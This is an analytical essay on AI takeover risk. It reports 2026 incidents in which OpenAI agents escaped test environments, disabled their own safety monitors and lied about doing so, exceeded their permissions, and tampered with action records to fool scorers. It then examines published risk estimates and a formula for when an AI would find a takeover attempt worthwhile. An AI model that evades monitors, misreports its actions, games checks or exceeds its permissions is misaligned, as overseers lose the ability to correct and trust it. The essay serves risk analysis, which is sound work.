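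On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. It warned the agencies involved, although the incidents did not appear to have exposed non-public information. News broke hours later that the company had paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026). OpenAI later attributed the pause to a different incident, in which a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

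Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Staging failures like this gives defenders a chance to learn before an AI does real damage, unless the AI suspects a test and holds back.

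Two more failures followed within a week, and both weakened the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to catch other failures. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes an agent that switched off security alerts on 3 October. It had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app, and apparently applied this to the alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was still investigating whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. The motive matters less than the result for estimating *d*, because an AI that disables a monitor by accident is just as hard to catch afterwards as one that does it deliberately.

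The full number of failures is probably larger than 19. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California sued OpenAI, claiming that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and had missed warnings before July, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). These are allegations, and the state may count differently from OpenAI. The detailed record comes from OpenAI, but other AI companies have reported similar incidents.

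### How final the failures were

The incidents don't yield a single value for *d*, because it depends on which models' later attempts one counts. Failure was final in practice for the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI shut it down and locked its weights away. But other OpenAI models went on to cause further incidents, so failure was not final for the group as a whole. An AI that cares only about its own survival would have reason to fear being shut down. People also have to worry about later models' attempts, because a takeover by one of them would be just as bad.

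There is evidence for titotal's view that failures make people more careful. OpenAI paused training twice and extended its monitoring. It also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, Live Science reports. The time between an incident and its disclosure fell from months to about two weeks. After the attack, the company built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would exceed its permissions. *GPT-6 Astra*, an OpenAI publication, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did so 48% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

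But the agent that removed its monitor on 6 October was running GPT-6 Astra. Developers had trained and tested for the failure they knew about, and a different one appeared. The responses were also brief compared with the speed of AI progress. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 7% in 11 days, so an 11-day pause helps defenders little unless they use it very well. By late November, about two months after shelving 6.1, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi called the new model "pretty misaligned" in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, though that is one user's judgement.

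A real takeover attempt might provoke a much stronger response than these incidents did. OpenAI was reacting to models that had cheated on tests and caused limited damage. If people caught an AI trying to seize power, governments might stop the training of similar models. The incidents may therefore understate *d* for an open attempt. They are better evidence about the small failures that come before one, such as escaping from a test environment or trying out stolen credentials. After those, OpenAI usually let other models continue, and sometimes even the same one.

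The incidents may also make detection look easier than it would be against an AI trying to hide what it was doing. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions, but in every case the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer. The agents made little effort to conceal their reasoning, yet some went unnoticed for weeks. In a later review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

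Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". She would be right if later AIs made fewer mistakes or hid them better. The failures of 2026 came from large numbers of models clumsily pursuing a short-term goal. An AI that followed Karnofsky's strategy of doing nothing until it was sure to win would not have appeared on OpenAI's list.

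## How much published risk estimates depend on planning without trial and error

RobertM said that nobody's estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends much on one-shot planning. Some of the people who made these estimates have also published their reasoning. At the end of *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, Ruthenis suggests that one of the main reasons people's estimates differ is how much importance they give to practical experience, which seems to conflict with RobertM's claim.

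Both could be right, because RobertM is talking only about one-shot plans, while Ruthenis is talking about learning from experience in general, by AI developers as well as by AIs. Two people who don't believe in one-shot plans may still disagree about the probability of catastrophe. One may give a low probability because they expect an AI to need thirty years of experiments, and the other a high one because they expect it to need three months. A commenter on the essay thought this disagreement followed from another one, about whether people will get to work with AIs slightly more powerful than themselves before they have to rely on far more powerful ones.

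### An estimate in six steps

Carlsmith's estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the easiest to check because he divides the route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at some important tasks | 65% | 65% |
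| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AIs in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

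He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the steps exactly. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without saying which steps had changed. He also warns that the numbers are unstable. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1 to 40%.

Carlsmith defines "planning" as making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. This definition doesn't require a plan to work the first time. One of his examples is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, and that person can miss a flight and book another. AlphaZero also counts as a planner, and it chooses each move after seeing its opponent's last one.

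Carlsmith's estimate doesn't require the AI to be a superintelligence either. The AI has to understand about as well as a human would what it could gain from more power, and it has to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. Carlsmith doesn't assume that AI abilities will jump suddenly or that a single AI will dominate the world. He says an AI might get much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. So RobertM's claim is correct for this estimate.

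### Where a need for experiments would lower the figure

Experiments matter most at the fifth step, where AIs that have already done great damage go on to disempower everyone. Carlsmith says an AI trying to improve its own abilities may need trial and error, and may have to wait for real-world feedback. Developing new technology can take laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which are hard to hide. A reader who thinks Carlsmith underrates these obstacles might halve the fifth probability from 40% to 20%, which would halve the total to about 2.6%. But Carlsmith already includes these obstacles among his reasons for doubting that an AI would succeed, so lowering his 40% because of them could count them twice.

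The fourth step would probably change as well. Carlsmith gives it a 35% chance of failing, partly because he expects a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar disaster. If AIs have to experiment where people can see them, there should be more warnings. The table shows how his total would change under different views about experiments, using my illustrative figures for the fourth and fifth steps and his for the rest.

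| Assumption | Fourth step | Fifth step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's own figures | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Experiments make takeover harder | 65% | 20% | 2.6% |
| They also give warnings that people act on | 50% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Experiments are little obstacle | 80% | 80% | 12.6% |
| Nothing stops the AIs after the third step | 100% | 100% | 19.8% |

Even the estimate in the last row is below 20%, so someone who accepts Carlsmith's other figures can't become nearly certain of catastrophe just by deciding that a superintelligence needs no experiments. They would also have to think that people are more likely to build such AIs than he estimates, or that aligning them is harder.

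Trial and error also affects that last question, but here the developers are the ones who need it. Carlsmith gives the third step only 40%, partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress and partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone deploys an AI. Someone who thinks developers can learn little from weaker AIs should raise that estimate, whatever they think about how AIs learn. This disagreement falls under Ruthenis's claim but not RobertM's.

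### When an attempt is worth the risk

Carlsmith later listed what an AI would need for a takeover attempt to make sense for it. It has to be able to make plans and act on them, to stick with a plan long enough to finish it, and to include takeover among the options it considers. It also has to care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for the takeover to happen and pay off. Finally, it has to prefer its best takeover plan to its best peaceful alternative.

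Sticking with a plan doesn't rule out course correction. It means that the AI won't drop the plan halfway for some other purpose. A need for experiments matters more for the final requirement, because the AI has to compare what it could win with what it could lose. Let *S* be the value the AI places on a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one and *B* the value of its best peaceful option. If *p* is its chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only if

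*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*,

which means that *p* must be greater than (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0. If its peaceful option is worth 80, it should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above 80%. If the peaceful option is worth 10, an 11% chance is enough. An AI that can't test its plan will often have a lower chance of success, so it may decide not to try. If the plan requires things the AI dislikes doing, such as lying or killing, success is worth less to it, and it needs a higher chance of success to justify trying.

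Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk mostly leave out this comparison, because they assume an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has done so. The AI gains very little by this. If it is already 99.9% sure the paperclip exists, even a 1% risk of losing it in a failed takeover is too high.

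Takeover could become easy for an AI because it has had ten years of practice running power grids and weapons factories with permission. But an AI that has just left the laboratory has had no such practice, so if takeover is easy for it, much of that ease would have to come from reasoning without experiments. RobertM's claim is least convincing for arguments that start with a newly released AI, since they may depend on something close to one-shot planning even if nobody lists it as a premise.

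People can also give a low estimate for reasons unrelated to experiments. A commenter who worries less than most about takeover argued that a war against humans and rival AIs would be expensive and risky, while an AI that wanted paperclips could work for wages and buy an enormous number of them. Someone replied that this was little comfort to people who also fear a peaceful takeover. The commenter didn't think a peaceful takeover would be very bad, so their low estimate depends partly on which futures they count as catastrophes.

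### Estimates close to certainty

Carlsmith asked several people, including Soares, to review his report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure "much too low" and put the risk above 77%. Soares used three steps, and Carlsmith also published a three-step version of his argument, so their figures can be compared directly.

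| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | How many times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the AIs | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Alignment is much harder than building misaligned AIs that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Misaligned AIs in use cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

The largest difference is in the third row, which covers everything that happens after people start using misaligned AIs. But Soares's reasons are mostly about people. He expects civilisation to respond so incompetently that we could fail even if alignment weren't very hard, and he doesn't think we would react adequately to warning shots. He also thinks few AIs could do serious damage while still being weak enough for us to correct, much as RobertM does. He and Carlsmith may also disagree about how easily an AI could gain a decisive strategic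 advantage, and that is where reasoning without experiments would help an AI most. If a sceptic persuaded Soares to halve the 95% in the third row, his total would still be about 38%.

Soares also objects to multiplying many probabilities together, which tends to produce a small number. He thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If six things must all go right and each is given a 90% chance, multiplying gives a 53% chance of survival and so a 47% risk. Carlsmith tried rewording his argument with fewer steps and in terms of survival, and still got a risk of about 5%, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

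Yudkowsky predicts that everyone will die if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, and he sets no deadline. To compare the other two estimates on a similar basis, we can assume that such AIs become possible by 2070. Carlsmith's estimate then rises to about 8% and Soares's to about 90%, so most of their disagreement remains.

Yudkowsky could give up the claim that an AI needs few experiments and still expect almost everyone to die, as Sable's three years of preparation show. But even a modest chance that people stop the AI would lower a near-certain estimate. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of success if it can prepare unnoticed. If there is a one in three chance that it must do visible experiments, and a one in three chance that people then stop it, its chance of success falls to about 84%. Keeping the estimate at 95% requires a reason to think one of those chances is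 much smaller. Yudkowsky usually disputes the first, while Soares, in his review, mainly disputes the second.

### What the forecasters doubted

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events, to estimate the same six steps. They gave the first three 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than Carlsmith's figures, but the last three only 25%, 5% and 40%. All six multiply to about 0.2%, although the group's direct estimate of the whole risk was 1%.

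Their figures imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AIs will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with about 14% for Carlsmith. But Carlsmith is eight times as confident that the damage would grow until humans lost power, and more than twice as confident that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. He regards the disagreement about whether it would be an existential catastrophe as largely a matter of ethics.

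This gives Ruthenis's claim some support, because the biggest gap is at the step where the AI's need for experiments matters most. The superforecasters were also more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment, so their lower total doesn't come from more confidence that developers will learn by trial and error. But we can't tell from a median of 5% why people doubted the step. One forecaster may think that AIs would need years of experiments, and another that governments would shut every AI down after a trillion-dollar disaster. A reader of the results asked what the forecasters had written to justify such low numbers.

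The same group gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. This question differs slightly from Carlsmith's because it assumes AGI arrives by 2070 and covers any AGI that gets out of control. Still, some of the group seem to expect much of the danger to come after Carlsmith's deadline.

The wording of a question can also greatly change the median answer. Carlsmith cites a 2017 survey in which AI experts gave a 30% or 50% chance, depending on how the researchers asked, that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2066. When the researchers asked about the "full automation of labor", the median was 3% or 10%. If researchers ask only for the probability of extinction, and not how it would happen, the answers can't show whether respondents imagined a one-shot plan, years of practice or no plan.

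Discussion might bring out the reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute organised a tournament in which forecasters and experts on particular risks tried to persuade one another, and some of the experts still disagreed with the superforecasters afterwards. But one participant said there was barely any debate in their group. If that was common, we can learn little from the tournament about which arguments would change people's minds.

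### Doubts that have little to do with experiments

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists sixteen gaps or objections, six of which are about whether AIs would have dangerous goals. For example, an AI might follow a pattern of useful behaviour without looking for new ways to achieve some larger aim. Its values might differ from ours no more than humans' values differ from each other's. It might care only about the next few months, which is too short a time for a takeover to be worthwhile. If one of these objections is right, the AI's ability to plan makes no difference.

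Other objections concern whether AIs could overpower us, and two of these are closely related to the dispute about experiments. In the first, Grace argues that humans owe their power less to individual intelligence than to knowledge that many people have accumulated and shared. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. On this view, we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to produce better weapons than a whole society can.

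The second is about how much room there is for improvement. There is very little in tic-tac-toe or in forecasting chaotic systems. Grace imagines a short golden age of science in which progress is very fast wherever thinking was the main obstacle, but not in medicine. But she guesses that many of the areas that matter have a lot of room for improvement.

Both objections are stronger against a fast takeover than a slow one. Grace says that AIs are probably better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so they could still gain power over time. Under one objection, she describes a world where AIs do most of the thinking within several decades, but by then people have long experience of dealing with AIs' attempts to grab power. She gives no overall probability. She concludes that it is reasonable to worry about AI, but doesn't see how anyone could think existential catastrophe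 is overwhelmingly likely.

Grace also applies the argument for catastrophe to companies. They have goals that differ from ours, can do things no individual can, and seek power, yet people mostly keep them under control. One could reply that companies are made of people, but Grace answers that the argument should then include this point and explain which differences make AI more dangerous. Companies are also good at trial and error, so that ability alone can't be enough for a takeover.

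Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the inference that an AI with goals will seek power. Many writers expect AIs with very different goals to want power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk depends on a strong version of this idea, which none of the leading defences establishes. Someone persuaded by this could believe that a superintelligence can design nanotechnology without experiments and still think takeover unlikely. These objections count against Ruthenis's claim, because people who agree about whether a superintelligence would need experiments can still disagree about what it would want.

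### The estimates side by side

The table lists what each forecast requires of the AI, including forecasts that give no exact number. Cotra's and Sokolsky's forecasts are the ones described earlier.

| Forecast | Route | Must the AI do without experiments? | Must nobody see it fail? | Must the decisive move work the first time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: about 5% by 2070, later over 10% | One or many AIs, fast or slow, by force or trade | No | No, though detection lowers its chances | Depends on the route |
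| Soares: over 77% by 2070 | Misaligned AIs and an incompetent human response | No | No, since he expects people to respond badly | Depends on the route |
| Yudkowsky: everyone dies if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions | Hacking, persuasion, new technology or several of these | Only in the fastest versions, and even those may allow a few | Mostly, until it is ready to strike | Yes, in his general description |
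| Cotra: more likely than not if companies race with only basic precautions | An AI that learns from the work people give it | No | No, if people only retrain it | Not always |
| Sokolsky: catastrophe at least thirty years after AGI | An AI that people trust with industry and experiments | No | Experiments can fail openly, but not an attack | Probably, since people would turn against AI after a failed attack |
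| Superforecasters: 1% by 2070 | Carlsmith's six steps | No | No | Depends on the route |
| Grace: a reasonable concern, with no number | Rapid destruction or a gradual gain in power | Nearly, for the fastest route | No, for the gradual route | No, for the gradual route |

Gradual disempowerment requires none of the three, because no AI has to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned AIs seeking power, so someone who takes gradual disempowerment seriously should add a separate probability for it.

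### Probability, speed and warning

Having to experiment makes an AI takeover slower, but it makes one less likely only if people use the extra time. Suppose that each year, while an AI prepares, people have a fixed chance of discovering what it intends and stopping it. The table shows the AI's chance of finishing its preparations.

| Chance that people stop it in a given year | 1 year of preparation | 5 years | 30 years |
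|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 0.1% |

Thirty years of experiments leave the AI with about three-quarters of the chance it would have had after one year if people are inattentive, but almost no chance if they are alert. Sokolsky's long delays therefore greatly reduce the risk only if people respond as titotal expects. An AI that experiments with permission may belong in the top row, since people can watch every experiment without learning how the AI intends to use the results.

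An estimate with a deadline can hide this difference. Carlsmith estimates the probability of catastrophe by 2070, but on Sokolsky's timetable catastrophe would come in 2070 or later, perhaps just too late to count. Sokolsky's argument would then reduce Carlsmith's estimate to almost zero without making catastrophe any less likely in the end.

The commenter who used pinball to answer Ruthenis took a similar view of the dispute about experiments, writing that a superintelligence might compress 500 years of research into five weeks or into fifty years, but "Final state's the same." The technology would end up the same either way, but humanity might not, because in fifty years people could do a lot to prepare or to stop the research.

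Warnings may not be enough to make people act. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. He thinks people could waste a warning about AI too. If developers punish an AI for lying, it might learn to tell only lies they can't detect, like Alex in Cotra's scenario. Some developers might also carry on despite the danger, which would pressure more cautious ones to do the same.

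In 2021 Carlsmith listed kinds of behaviour that should worry people if early AIs showed them: lying to humans, escaping from contained environments, getting unauthorised access to resources and tampering with rewards. OpenAI's agents did something resembling each of these in 2026. This suggests that developers' methods don't reliably produce well-behaved AIs, which is a reason to raise the probability he gave to the third step. The incidents could also be a reason to lower his probability for the fourth step, since he thinks early warnings are better than late ones, but only if developers correct more than the behaviour they caught.
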